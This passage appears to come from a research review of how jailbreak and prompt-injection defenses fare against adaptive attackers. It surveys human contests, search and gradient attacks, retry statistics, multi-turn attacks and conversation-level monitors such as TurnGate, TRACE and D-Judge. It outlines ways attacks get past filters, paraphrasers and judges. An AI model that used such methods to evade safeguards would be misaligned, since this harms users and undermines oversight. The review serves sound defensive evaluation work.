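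They beat every challenge, though most individual submissions failed. With MELON protecting a reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, only 0.4% of submissions succeeded, compared with 11.1% on the same task without MELON. That low average makes MELON look like a good defense, and it might be one against a careless attacker. But an attacker who keeps trying can find a submission that works and reuse it.

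For the four defenses other than MELON, Nasr and colleagues give 24 comparisons of a model with and without the defense. In 16 of them, a higher share of submissions succeeded against the defended model. The defenses are unlikely to have made the models that much weaker. The success rate per submission depends heavily on who submits, and the mix of skilled and unskilled contestants probably differed between the defended and undefended challenges. Both challenges also used the same task, so contestants may have reused attacks from one on the other.

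### People against search

Nasr and colleagues had results from both the contest and the search attack for 29 combinations of task, model and defense. The search attack succeeded in 69% of them within 800 queries. The contestants, taken together, succeeded in all 29, generally with fewer queries.

The gap between people and the search program is smaller than this result suggests. Up to several hundred people worked on each combination independently, while the program ran once, with no restarts. Its results varied a lot between runs, so several runs would probably have found more. Only three people tried all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the program, which beat the other two. However, the contest site also asked people to let the assistant finish the user's own task, which the program did not have to do.

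So a single run of a 2025 search program was about as good as a strong individual and much worse than a crowd. The comparison is dated, because Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the attacks and attack agents in late 2026 can use much stronger models. But the lesson for evaluators applies even if people are no longer better. In 31% of these combinations, an evaluator who relied on the program alone would have recorded that the defense held, when someone in the contest had already broken it.

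### Attacks that worked on tasks nobody had tuned them for

One possible objection is that an attacker who gets hundreds of tries at one case will eventually find an attack that works only on that case. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025) describes an earlier government test that is relevant to this objection. Staff used AgentDojo to test an assistant running on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the models most resistant to prompt injection. The upgraded model resisted the known attacks much better than the previous version had.

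The team and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model using a random subset of the user tasks in AgentDojo's office environment, and tested them on held-out tasks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments, which cover banking, travel and workplace chat.

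The attackers had adapted to the model, not to each test case, so the rise from 11% to 81% can't come from overfitting to individual tasks. However, the held-out part was the user's task, and the attacker's goals may have been the same in both sets, so the test shows less about whether an attack works for a new goal. Separately, CAISI found that repeated attempts also raise success.

The new attacks were as static as the old ones once the team had found them. Anyone could store them, replay them against this model and get a high ASR. The old collection gave a low score because it lacked attacks suited to the new model, so CAISI had people look for some. CAISI also added three attacker goals missing from AgentDojo: running a program from an untrusted address, sending away files in bulk, and phishing the user's contacts. The assistant often carried these out as well.

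### What knowledge of the defense adds

An attack can improve because someone optimized it harder or because someone designed it around the defense. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) made the clearest attempt to separate the two in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They tested eight defenses on two small agents, one built on Vicuna-7B and one on Llama3-8B, using 100 prompt-injection cases. The attacker had full access to the agent and the defense, and mostly used gradients to compute a string to place next to the malicious instruction.

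All the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time. On the Llama agent, they did far better against defenses than the plain instructions had done with no defense, which succeeded only 9% of the time.

Zhan and colleagues also tested two defenses with strings they had optimized against the undefended agent. The first is a perplexity filter, which blocks text that is improbable according to a language model, as most optimized strings are. The second uses a model to paraphrase all outside text before the agent reads it, which tends to destroy any exact wording the attack depends on.

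| Defense | Agent | ASR, optimized without the defense in mind | ASR, optimized against the defense |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity filter | Vicuna-7B | 24% | 76% |
| Perplexity filter | Llama3-8B | 22% | 61% |
| Paraphrasing | Vicuna-7B | 53% | 79% |
| Paraphrasing | Llama3-8B | 8% | 54% |

Adapting the attacks to the defense raised their success rates by 26 to 52 percentage points. Some of that increase could come from the extra optimization steps the adaptive versions ran. For the filter, though, the mechanism is clear, because an attack that produces readable text gives it almost nothing to detect.

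In the same study, such attacks seemed to weaken as the interaction got longer. To steal data, the attacker must get the agent to take two harmful actions, fetching the data and then sending it away, but the string is designed to trigger only the first. Averaged across the defenses, the adaptive attacks on the Vicuna agent succeeded in 90% of single-action cases but 68% of data-theft cases. On the Llama agent, the figures were 87% and 57%.

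Zhan and colleagues also tried 16 AgentDojo cases, whose contexts are nearly four times as long and often include several rounds of tool use. The attack succeeded in 9 cases with no defense, 7 with a warning added to the agent's instructions, and 5 with a detector. Without the computed string, it succeeded in at most one case in each setup. Even with the string, success rates were well below those on shorter contexts. The researchers suspect that longer contexts make the string harder to optimize.

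### A smaller rise, and a defense that mostly held

The most recent of the four studies is *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, from June 2026, which introduces a defense called RETA. It first compares seven existing defenses under five static attacks and six adaptive ones. These are the highest ASRs that any attack of each type achieved on one of the two models, Qwen3-4B:

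| Defense | Best static attack (420 cases) | Best adaptive attack (40 cases) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 46.2% | 57.5% |
| Spotlighting | 45.7% | 52.5% |
| Data Sentinel | 33.6% | 50.0% |
| PromptGuard | 31.2% | 57.5% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 25.5% | 27.5% |
| MELON | 6.0% | 30.0% |
| PIGuard | 5.7% | 50.0% |
| MetaSecAlign | 4.5% | 25.0% |
| RETA | 3.3% | 7.5% |

Across the seven existing defenses, the average rose from 21.7% to 41.8%. On the other model, Llama-3.1-8B, it rose by 11.5 percentage points. The three defenses that looked strongest against static attacks had some of the largest increases, and PIGuard went from second best of the seven to roughly level with Spotlighting. Unlike in the Gemini results, part of the ranking from the static test was badly wrong.

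For each model, the researchers selected the 40 adaptive cases by taking ten from each of AgentDojo's four environments. They chose only cases where at least one simple static attack had succeeded against the undefended model, and preferred those where the assistant also completed the user's task.

The selection of the 40 cases could account for much of the gap. PIGuard's 5.7% means that the best static attack succeeded in 24 of 420 cases. If all 24 were among the 40, the static ASR on those 40 would have been 60%, higher than the adaptive one. That is very unlikely, but the 40 likely include more than their share of the 24. Static scores on the same 40 cases would show how much of the rise comes from the adaptive attack rather than the selection.

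Adaptive attacks can also be weak. The six adaptive attacks averaged an ASR of 32.1% on the undefended Qwen model, slightly below the static attacks' 33.3%, even though the adaptive attacks were run on easier cases. Only the best of the six, a smaller version of Nasr and colleagues' search with 200 queries per case, clearly did better than the static average. An evaluator who had picked one of the other five might have concluded that adaptation makes no difference.

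RETA did well against the search attack, failing in only 7.5% of cases. It trains a model to check, after reading outside text, whether its next action follows from what the user asked for. The training attacks come from an attacker model that is rewarded for succeeding and for using strategies unlike those it has already found. This variety seems to help, since a version trained only on static attacks failed in 50% of cases, while one trained on the varied attacks but without the full method failed in 17.5%. RETA lowered the Qwen model's score on ordinary tasks by only about one percentage point.

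RETA's average ASR over the six adaptive attacks was 2.9% on Qwen and 3.8% on Llama. But as with image classifiers, the attacker's best result on each case matters more than the average. On Qwen, the six attacks succeeded seven times in total, and the strongest succeeded three times. An attacker with all six methods would therefore have broken between 3 of the 40 cases (7.5%), if the successes overlapped as much as possible, and 7 (17.5%), if they all fell on different cases. Even the lower figure has a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 20%.

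The search program also received only a general description of what it could observe about the target, and no explanation of how RETA works. RETA has therefore been tested against a live attacker with a general method, but not yet against one who knows the defense. MELON's ASR rose by 19 points when the attacker knew how the defense worked. An attacker who knows RETA might start with the failures in which the model correctly identified an instruction as untrusted and then followed it anyway, as happened in some cases.

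### Are these attackers realistic?

Nasr and colleagues chose different attacks for different defenses. This is a fair way to test whether a near-zero ASR was accurate, because one effective attack is enough to show that it wasn't. But their results can't be used to rank the twelve defenses, which faced different attackers on different benchmarks.

The twelve defenses also don't represent everything a developer could build. For the search attack, the researchers left out systems such as CaMeL, which plan their actions before reading any outside text, because in most of the chosen cases an injection could not have changed the plan. Planning this way limits those systems to a narrower range of tasks. Some ordinary models also resist injections quite well, as Claude Opus 4.5 did in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena.

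The attackers' access is a more serious concern. Zhan and colleagues assumed that the attacker could read the model's internals, and they say that attackers with less access need study too. The reinforcement-learning attacks used scores based on the probability the target model assigned to the desired text, and the one on Data Sentinel also used the probability of the secret key. The search attack on filters used the filter's confidence score. A stranger who hides an instruction in an email normally sees none of this, and usually can't see the assistant's reasoning, which the contestants could. But the contestants beat every challenge without scores, access to internals, or knowledge of the defenses.

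Nasr and colleagues respond to the concern about budgets by arguing that the evidence for a defense should be that evaluators tried as hard as they could to break it and failed. No test can prove a defense robust, and a weak attack that fails is hardly evidence. They see the work as closer to computer security, where experts write attacks by hand for a particular system, than to ordinary machine learning, where doing well on most known cases is useful. They grant that filters have practical value against unsophisticated attackers. This distinction seems reasonable. A bank can use the worst-case score to judge what a determined criminal could do, while a company that mostly worries about casual attackers may care more about scores against weaker attacks.

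Successful attacks also typically used far fewer queries than the limit of 800. On Gemini with no defense, the median successful search took 13 queries. With Spotlighting or Prompt Sandwiching it took 14, and with PIGuard, the defense that required the most, it took 46. An attacker may not need even that many for every target, since CAISI's attacks also worked on tasks that weren't used to develop them.

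### From single texts to conversations

The four studies show directly that static tests with single texts greatly overstated the robustness of many defenses against prompt injection and of a few against jailbreaks. None of them tested the same defense against both replayed attack dialogues and a live multi-turn attacker. Their attackers worked in rounds, but the target generally received a new text each round, with no memory of the earlier ones. The paper on RETA explicitly leaves multi-turn attacks to later work because the benchmarks for them do not yet exist.

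RR, the training method used in Circuit Breakers, was tested against both human attackers and the reinforcement-learning attack. It was one of four defenses in Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks, where its ASR was 5.4% under the best automated attack and 51.7% when people attacked it over several turns. The reinforcement-learning attack later reached 100% without a conversation. RR's early low score did not hold up in either test, but the tests used different sets of behaviors and different judges, so 51.7% and 100% can't be compared to decide which approach is better.

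For other defenses, the argument relies on an analogy with single-turn attacks. The analogy is fairly good, because the reasons for the gap between benchmark scores and scores under adaptive attack have little to do with the number of messages. Developers fit a defense to the attacks they know, the benchmark contains similar attacks, and a live attacker looks for different ones. Conversations add further reasons to expect a gap, since the attacker can learn from each reply and a replayed dialogue can stop making sense when the model's replies differ from the original ones.

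But the size of the gap may not carry over to multi-turn attacks. A refusal stays in the conversation and can make the target more likely to refuse again, and a monitor has more text to examine with each turn. Each attempt also takes longer, so the same budget allows fewer of them. Zhan and colleagues' results on longer contexts also suggest that an attack prepared in advance becomes less effective as the interaction goes on, though an attacker who writes each message after reading the last reply would not have the same difficulty. The jump from 1% to 99% is therefore not a forecast for a chatbot that scores 1% on recorded dialogues.

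## How much of the difference is adaptation and how much is extra attempts?

A live attacker can learn from the target, but it usually also gets more attempts than a recorded attack. In Nasr and colleagues' tests of prompt-injection defenses, the search program could query the target up to 800 times per case, whereas AgentDojo normally gives a static attack one attempt. A skeptic could argue that the attack success rate (ASR) rose because the attacker made more attempts, and that nobody has shown it learned anything.

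If the higher ASR comes from extra attempts, evaluators can keep their recorded dialogues and replay each one many times, but they need an attacker that responds to the model's replies if it comes from adaptation.

### What retries can do without learning

Suppose each attempt on a case succeeds with probability p, whatever happened on earlier attempts. The chance of at least one success in k attempts has the same form as the earlier formula for a judge's false alarms:

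1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A 1% chance per attempt becomes about 60% over 90 attempts, as Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*.

CAISI measured the effect of retries in its tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its staff took attacks for five harmful tasks and tried each one 25 times. Because the model's behavior varies from run to run, the average ASR rose from 57% to 80%. (Retries probably don't explain the larger jump in CAISI's tests, from 11% with old attacks to 81% with new ones, since AgentDojo scores one attempt per case.)

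The formula would have predicted a success rate above 80%, because at 57% per attempt, at least one of 25 independent attempts would almost always succeed. The attacks must therefore have had little or no chance in roughly a fifth of the cases.

Such differences between cases strongly affect how much retries raise the ASR. Suppose a target has an ASR of 10% on one attempt. If every case has a 10% chance of success, 15 independent attempts raise the ASR to 79%. If a tenth of the cases always succeed and the others never do, the ASR stays at 10% however often the attacker tries. Real targets fall somewhere in between, so putting the average chance into the formula gives an upper bound on what independent retries could achieve, and usually overestimates it.

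Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, let the chance vary between cases according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. If its two shape parameters are a and b, the ASR after a large number of attempts N is approximately

1 − [Γ(a + b) / Γ(b)] · N⁻ᵃ

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. When many cases have a chance of success close to zero, a is small and retries raise the success rate slowly. An attack can therefore start behind another and overtake it. Against GPT-4.1 mini, an attack that makes random changes to a request's letters did worse on the first attempt than a model trained to write attacks, but it was ahead by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, its success rate was 93%, compared with 75% for the trained model.

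Repeating a request can get a model to comply even without an attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 supposedly forbidden requests, unaltered, to a small Llama 2 model and sampled 50 replies to each with the randomness set high. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. An earlier study had tried 17 jailbreak methods on the same model with about as many attempts each. The best method reached 88%, and most stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, and some of the requests were harmless, but most of those methods seem to have added little, if anything, to repeated asking.

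Nguyen and colleagues did something similar with 50 requests and another copy of the small Llama 2 model. None of the requests succeeded on a single try. With 100 replies to each, the ASR was 100% according to a rule that looks for refusal phrases, 50% according to a model judge, and about 42% according to an informal human check. The first figure is so high mostly because the rule counts incoherent text as a success, but the other two suggest that repetition alone was enough for nearly half of the requests to succeed.

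Results like these undermine some claims about adaptation. For example, *AutoAdv* (2025) reports that an automated attacker succeeded 35% of the time in one turn and 86% in five, and attributes the improvement to adaptation. But five independent attempts, each with a 35% chance of success, could reach 88%.

### One round against fifteen

The Security Arena benchmark by Jain and colleagues allows a more direct check, because its target starts every round afresh. With only the first round counted, the ASR was 0% for Claude Opus 4.6, 0% for GPT-5.4 and 1.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Over all 15 rounds it was 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%. This table pools the three targets and compares the results with what the retry formula predicts from the first round:

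| Rounds counted | Successful runs (of 945) | ASR | Prediction from independent retries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 35 | 3.7% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 48 | 5.1% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 85 | 9.0% | 3.1% |
| 15 | 108 | 11.4% | 4.7% |

Independent retries would account for less than half of the final ASR. But this prediction is based on only three first-round successes, too few to be conclusive. The 95% interval for the first-round rate runs from about 0.1% to 0.9%, and at the upper end 15 tries would yield an ASR of 13%, more than the attackers achieved. All three first-round successes were against Gemini, and for that target alone the formula predicts 13.4%, close to the actual 16.8%.

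The timing of the successes is more informative. If every run had a fixed chance of success per round, new successes would tend to decline over time, because the easiest cases would succeed first and drop out. Instead, 3 runs succeeded in the first round and 32 in the next two. With fixed chances, at least a third of those 35 successes would have come in round one on average, and the probability of three or fewer in that round is below one in a thousand.

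So the later attempts were better than the first, but the target's replies may not be the reason. An attack agent might open with an obvious request and move on to subtler ones however the target replies.

### Equal attempts, with and without a history

To test whether the replies mattered, Jain and colleagues gave two groups of attackers 15 attempts each. One group could see its earlier messages, the target's replies and the scores, while the other started each attempt without them. The attackers who could see this history succeeded in 13 of 36 runs, and the others succeeded in 0 of 36.

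This is the strongest evidence in Security Arena that adaptation matters, because both groups of attackers had the same number of attempts. The attackers without a history made about 540 attempts and never succeeded. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, since the 95% interval for their success rate ends at 9.6%, while the interval for attackers with a history starts at about 22%.

Still, each group had only 36 runs, and the runs cover only three of the 21 scenarios. In one the target reviews code with a security flaw, in another it lists tasks from a meeting, and in the third it must keep a previous user's password secret. Attackers tend to do well in these scenarios. The same combinations of scenario, attacker and target had an ASR of 32% in the main experiment, compared with 11.4% overall. A live attacker's history can't add much in scenarios where the attacker almost never succeeds,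 so the average effect across the whole benchmark is probably far smaller than 36 percentage points.

Two of the 13 successes are also doubtful, because approving code that the attacker had repaired is hardly a security failure. Without them, the result is 11 successes against 0.

The benefit of a history depended heavily on the attacker. Opus succeeded in 11 of 18 runs with a history, and GPT-5.4 in only 2 of 18. An evaluator who used only GPT-5.4 might have concluded that feedback hardly helps.

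An attacker that can't see its earlier messages may also write nearly the same one 15 times. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a paper on jailbreaks by repeated sampling, warns that repeated attempts mean little unless they really differ. Jain and colleagues didn't test an attacker that could see its own messages but not the replies, so some of the gap could come from more varied messages rather than learning about the target.

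*CoER* (2026), which presents a defense against prompt injection, includes a larger experiment that separates these kinds of information. Its attacker had at most three attempts on each of 1,187 cases, and the target was Qwen3.5-9B without the defense:

| What the attacker could use | ASR |
| --- | --- |
| Everything | 38.8% |
| No earlier attempts of its own | 35.8% |
| No view of the target's latest behavior | 36.8% |
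| A history from other tasks | 36.0% |
| No feedback or history at all | 29.6% |

The attacker succeeded about three quarters as often without feedback as with it. Removing one kind of information lowered its success rate by only 2 to 3 points, perhaps because the attacker could infer much of it from the rest. The attacker had also been trained beforehand, so it may already have learned much of what it could learn from feedback, and three attempts gave it little time to learn anything new.

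*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found no benefit from adapting between turns in initial experiments on 100 requests. Its automated attacker had ten turns and was told after each one whether it had got past a monitor and whether the target had complied. It did no better than ten independent repetitions of the first turn. The developers then used an optimization program to improve the attacker's instructions, which raised its single-turn success rate from 20% to 26%. This is also adaptation, but it happens before the attack on any particular request.

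Some attackers can learn more than they can express in a message. In *Red-TTT* (2026), an attacker that retrained itself during the attack outperformed a fixed attacker that generated the same number of attempts.

The most likely reason these results disagree is that the targets differed in how often first attempts succeeded. When a first attempt works 20% of the time, as with the Gemini attacker, an attacker can often succeed by repeating it. Security Arena's targets almost never fell in the first round, so repeating first attempts would have helped little. If this explanation is right, adaptation will matter more as defenses get better at stopping first attempts. But the studies also differ in their attackers, budgets and tasks, and nobody seems to have varied the target's resistance while holding everything else constant.

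### When the target keeps the conversation

The retry formula holds only if one attempt doesn't affect the next. This is roughly true if the attacker opens a new conversation each time, but not if the failed attempts are still in the target's context.

When Jain and colleagues let the target remember the conversation, the attack success rate fell from 57.4% to 31.5% across three scenarios, with Opus attacking all three models.

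Nearly all of the drop came from the scenario about meeting tasks, where successful attacks fell from 13 of 18 to 1 of 18. They fell only from 13 to 11 in the password scenario and stayed at 5 in the one about accepting a conference paper. The average drop of 26 percentage points is therefore a poor guide to how much memory helps on any particular task.

The attacker's instructions in that comparison described a target without memory. Jain and colleagues also wrote a version for targets that keep the conversation, and the attacker did even worse with that version, succeeding in 8 of 54 runs (14.8%). The new instructions may have been poor, since they led to only 2 successes in 54 runs against fresh sessions. The same attacker model's ASR on the same three scenarios ranged from 4% to 57%, depending on its instructions and the target's memory.

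For multi-turn attacks, this weakens the skeptic's case somewhat. An attacker who keeps trying in one conversation may gain less from each extra attempt than the formula implies, so persistence alone should explain less of a high ASR. An attacker who can freely start new conversations avoids this problem.

### What a larger budget buys

Zhang and colleagues measured how much budgets matter in multi-turn jailbreaks. They first ran five published attacks on 159 forbidden behaviors, using settings close to those of the original papers and allowing up to 50 exchanges with the target. They then allowed at most 10 exchanges, with no restarts and no more than three retries per turn. Qwen2.5-32B, a 2024 model, wrote the attacks.

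Under the tighter budget, X-Teaming, an attack that can start over with up to ten different plans, had its ASR on GPT-5 fall from 56.6% to 31.8%. The ASR of Crescendo, which follows one general strategy and bases each message on the last reply, was almost unchanged (24.1% to 24.8%). On the three other models, X-Teaming's ASR fell by 16 to 31 points, while Crescendo's changed by at most 5.

So a large part of X-Teaming's original score came from the number of plans it could try. With five times as many exchanges, its success rate rose from 31.8% to 56.6%. Five independent tries at 31.8% would reach 85% if all the behaviors were equally hard, so almost every plan apparently fails on some behaviors.

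The judge can distort the comparison even more than the budget does. On GPT-4o, an attack called Foot-in-the-Door (FITD) had an ASR of 86.8% when scored by its own judge. The tighter budget lowered this by only 7.5 points, but when Zhang and colleagues kept the large budget and required three judges to agree, the ASR fell to 17.6%. This requirement is strict and probably discards some real successes, but most of the original score still seems to have come from a lenient judge rather than from adaptation or extra attempts.

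These are the results on GPT-5 with each control separately and with both:

| Attack | Large budget, own judge | Small budget, own judge | Large budget, three judges | Small budget, three judges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| FITD | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
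| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

Crescendo rises from last place to second, and FITD falls from second place to last. Someone who read only the first column would be mostly wrong about which attacks to worry about.

Nguyen and colleagues found a similar reversal with two simpler attacks on the small model Vicuna-7B. The first attack had an ASR of 64% when it could draw up to 25 replies, while the second had 32% with only one reply. When both could draw at most five, the first had 16% and the second 66%. The change also left the first attack with fewer starting points, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal. Equal numbers of replies also don't mean equal effort, since some attacks use other models to write and grade their messages. *AutoPI* (2026), which presents an automated attacker for prompt injection, reports how its ASR changes as the budget grows instead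 of relying on a single budget.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for differences that remain when the budget is fixed. They allowed Crescendo 20 exchanges with GPT-4o and replaced one part of it at a time with the matching part of another attack. Replacing the part that writes the messages lowered the ASR substantially. Changing how the attack rewrites failed messages, or how it decides when to retry, had a more moderate effect.

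The message writers from Crescendo and X-Teaming did best, and these are the only two of the five attacks that write each message based on the replies so far. This fits the view that adaptation within a conversation matters even when the number of attempts is equal, but it doesn't prove it. The message writers also differ in their instructions and examples, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test Crescendo's with the replies hidden. They also combined the best parts of two attacks into a new one, which beat both on 19 of 21 models under a controlled budget.

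### Repeating one strategy instead of planning many

Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues supports the skeptic more strongly. X-Teaming prepares a set of distinct plans and uses a different one for each run. Crescendo has only one general strategy, but its attacking model chooses words partly at random, so its runs can also differ. The researchers gave both attacks the same methods for rewriting messages and deciding when to retry, then ran each up to 15 times on the behaviors it had not yet broken. Crescendo reached a high ASR within the first few runs. X-Teaming improved more gradually and ended with about the same ASR.

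Repeating one strategy can work this well because small differences add up over a conversation. A slightly different opening gets a different reply, which changes the next message, and after a few turns two runs of the same strategy may share little wording. Conversations that follow different plans may also become more alike. On Llama-3-70B, X-Teaming's opening messages varied more between runs than Crescendo's, with an average similarity in meaning of 0.756 against 0.784 (1 means identical). Averaged over all turns, both scored 0.784. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the conversations converge because they all lead toward the same forbidden behavior.

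The skeptic is therefore right that extra runs, rather than elaborate planning, may be the whole reason an attack with ten plans beats a single run of a simpler one. The simpler attack should get ten runs too. But in every run, Crescendo still reads the target's replies and rewrites messages that fail. The experiment compares two adaptive attackers, so it doesn't show that repetition can replace feedback.

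It also gives little reason to think that replaying each dialogue many times would repair a static benchmark. Crescendo's runs differ because both sides of the conversation can change, whereas in a replay only the target's random variation can change the outcome. If the target answers almost identically each time, fifteen replays test little more than one does.

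## Do defenses designed for long conversations hold up better?

Most of the defenses that adaptive attackers have broken evaluate one piece of text at a time. Researchers have since proposed defenses for conversations, and several groups tested theirs against live attackers. These defenses had much lower attack success rates (ASRs) than ordinary filters. But almost nobody has attacked one of them with a method designed to defeat it.

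### Why single messages mislead

*One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points out that two people can send the same messages for different reasons. A student and an intruder might both ask how a type of computer intrusion works, which systems are exposed to it, and how investigators detect it. A filter that checks one message at a time would find little to flag in either case.

Monitoring only the user's side of the conversation may not be enough either. The same questions can be harmless if the model answers in general terms and dangerous if it supplies working details. A monitor that never sees the replies can't tell these cases apart, so it must either block many honest users or let some attacks through.

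Showing the whole conversation to an ordinary filter hardly helps. Shen and colleagues gave Llama Guard the conversation history, the latest message and the model's pending reply, and it still missed 99.8% of attack dialogues about chemistry and cybersecurity, because Llama Guard is designed to catch openly harmful text and these dialogues contained little of it.

### Keeping a running score

Several monitors estimate the risk of the whole conversation and update the estimate at each turn. *THRD* (2026) describes one that combines the latest message, the history and the model's replies. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) objects that such designs reduce a conversation to a single score, which can hide a few revealing messages among many harmless ones. The monitor in *THRD* checks each reply only after the user has received it, and uses the result at the next turn. This delay is reasonable if a single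 reply rarely completes an attack, but the warning comes too late when one does.

*SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2025) trains a separate model to find hidden intent and warn the target model. It reports a 51.2% reduction in attack success rate.

Retests by other groups suggest some caution about such results. *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness Against Multi-Turn Jailbreaking Attacks* treats a conversation as a system that moves between states, and trains a filter, the neural barrier function (NBF), to keep the conversation in safe states. Two groups later ran live attack programs against NBF. In one retest, it lowered the average attack success rate only from 58.3% to 50.2%, and in the other from 74.9% to 50.6%. In the second retest, two of the seven attacks succeeded only 7.5% of the time while two others succeeded more than 85%, so the average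 depends heavily on which attacks an evaluator picks. Both groups were presenting competing defenses and may not have configured NBF as well as its developers would have.

### Deciding when to stop

TurnGate, the monitor that Shen and colleagues built, reads each reply before the user does and either passes it on or ends the conversation. It tries to block at turn

t* = min { t : S(Hₜ₋₁, qₜ, r̃ₜ, x) = 1 }

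Here r̃ₜ is the reply the model has written but not yet sent. S is 1 if the conversation, including that reply, would contain enough information to achieve the forbidden goal x, which never happens in a harmless conversation. Training rewards a block at exactly t* and penalizes blocks that come too early, too late or in harmless conversations.

On recorded dialogues, TurnGate missed 17.7% of the attacks, stopped 41.4% at the right turn and stopped the rest too early. It also cut off 16.6% of the harmless conversations. Shen and colleagues deliberately gave these the same technical vocabulary as the attacks, so ordinary users would probably see fewer interruptions.

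They then tested TurnGate against a live attack agent that read the replies, backed out of blocked paths and tried others. The agent's ASR was 26% with the smallest budget and just under 68% with a budget five times as large. The four studies of adaptive attacks lacked a comparison like this, but it doesn't isolate the effect of adaptation. The 17.7% is a share of dialogues and the 68% is a share of goals reached after many attempts, so persistence may explain much of the difference.

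The live agent had also produced TurnGate's training dialogues. TurnGate lowered the ASR of a different attack program too, but by less. It also did less well on unfamiliar subjects. After training only on chemistry, it missed 50.3% of the cybersecurity dialogues, compared with 20.8% after training on cybersecurity.

In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model to decide for itself how to respond. Before each answer, the model lists signs of manipulation in the conversation and rates how plausible an innocent and a hostile reading are. It then answers fully, answers with caution or declines. They tested the model with seven live attack methods on 120 forbidden behaviors that they had kept out of training.

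TRACE reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) from 74.9% to 14.5%, while the next-best defense allowed 31.4%. Five of the seven attack methods had supplied conversations for TRACE's training. Those five averaged 12.5% against TRACE and the other two averaged 19.6%, so the protection seems to extend beyond the attacks it was trained on. But an attacker can use more than one method. The best single method succeeded on 21.7% of the behaviors, and if the seven methods succeeded on different behaviors, together they could have broken nearly all of them. Retries also raised the success rate of a separate single-message attack agent against TRACE, from 11.7% within three attempts to 38.3% within ten.

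TRACE seems to affect ordinary users little. It fully answered 93.3% of harmless requests on sensitive topics, about the same as the undefended model, and wrote about 250 extra tokens of reasoning per turn in ordinary conversations. The sensitive-topic requests were single messages, so they don't show how often it would refuse requests in a long, legitimate conversation about a sensitive subject. In ordinary multi-turn conversations, it almost never flagged signs of manipulation.

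TurnGate and TRACE were both tested against a live attacker using a general method. Miah and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows the format of TRACE's reasoning could try to manipulate that reasoning or avoid the 11 signs TRACE looks for, but they did not test such an attacker.

### Steering the model from inside

A protective prompt can lose its effect as a conversation grows. In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) inserted long passages of unrelated text between the prompt and the attack, and the model eventually resisted the attack less well than it did with no prompt. Their own defense, from September 2026, acts on every token, so its effect doesn't fade in this way.

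They had Claude write about 18,000 documents in which an AI behaves according to Anthropic's published statement of values for Claude. They also made a similar set based on a handbook about careful work, with no ethical content. They trained an adapter, a small add-on to a model, on each set and subtracted the handbook adapter from the values adapter. This removes what the two sets share, such as their style, and should leave mostly the values. The resulting adapter changes either the model's weights or its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text.

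Against two live multi-turn attacks on a small Qwen model, the values add-on alone raised the share of attacks that failed by about 15 percentage points, and the adapter raised it by about 30. Neither was trained on harmful requests. The effects on three other small models were somewhat smaller and less consistent.

The adapter reduces the model's usefulness more than TRACE does. It raised refusals of harmless requests by 10 to 18 points and lowered scores in coding and tool use. A provider could limit these effects by increasing the adapter's strength only in suspicious sessions. Lowet and Kurzeja tested the adapter against attackers using a general method, but not against attacks optimized to defeat it.

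### Spoiling the attacker's feedback

In June 2026, Gong, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *D-Judge*, proposed corrupting the judge's scores that guide many attack agents. Their defense, also called D-Judge, rewrites every reply before it leaves the system, keeping the meaning but changing the wording. If R is the rewriter, the attacker's score becomes

eₜ = E(R(rₜ), x)

The rewriter makes replies sound more harmful than they are. The attack agent may then stop because its judge reports a success that never happened, or build on a message that achieved nothing. A second program checks that the old and new versions imply each other, and asks for another rewrite if they don't. When people checked a sample, 90% of the rewrites that this program had accepted contained the same usable information as the original. (*HoneyTrap* (2026) had already proposed deceiving attackers, but its response depends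 on how malicious the user seems. D-Judge treats everybody alike.)

Gong and colleagues ran five live attack methods on GPT-4o with 159 forbidden behaviors. QwenGuard was the best of the ten conventional defenses they tried:

| Attack | No defense | QwenGuard | D-Judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crescendo | 81.8% | 54.7% | 12.0% |
| Chain of Attack | 75.5% | 54.1% | 6.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 37.1% | 20.1% | 2.5% |
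| Foot-in-the-Door | 24.1% | 15.1% | 5.0% |
| X-Teaming | 73.0% | 58.0% | 17.0% |
| Average | 58.3% | 40.4% | 8.6% |

Because D-Judge misleads judges, the researchers scored the target's original reply at the point where each attack ended. This avoids counting false successes, but when a misleading score stopped an attack early, the attack counts as a failure, even if a few more messages would have worked.

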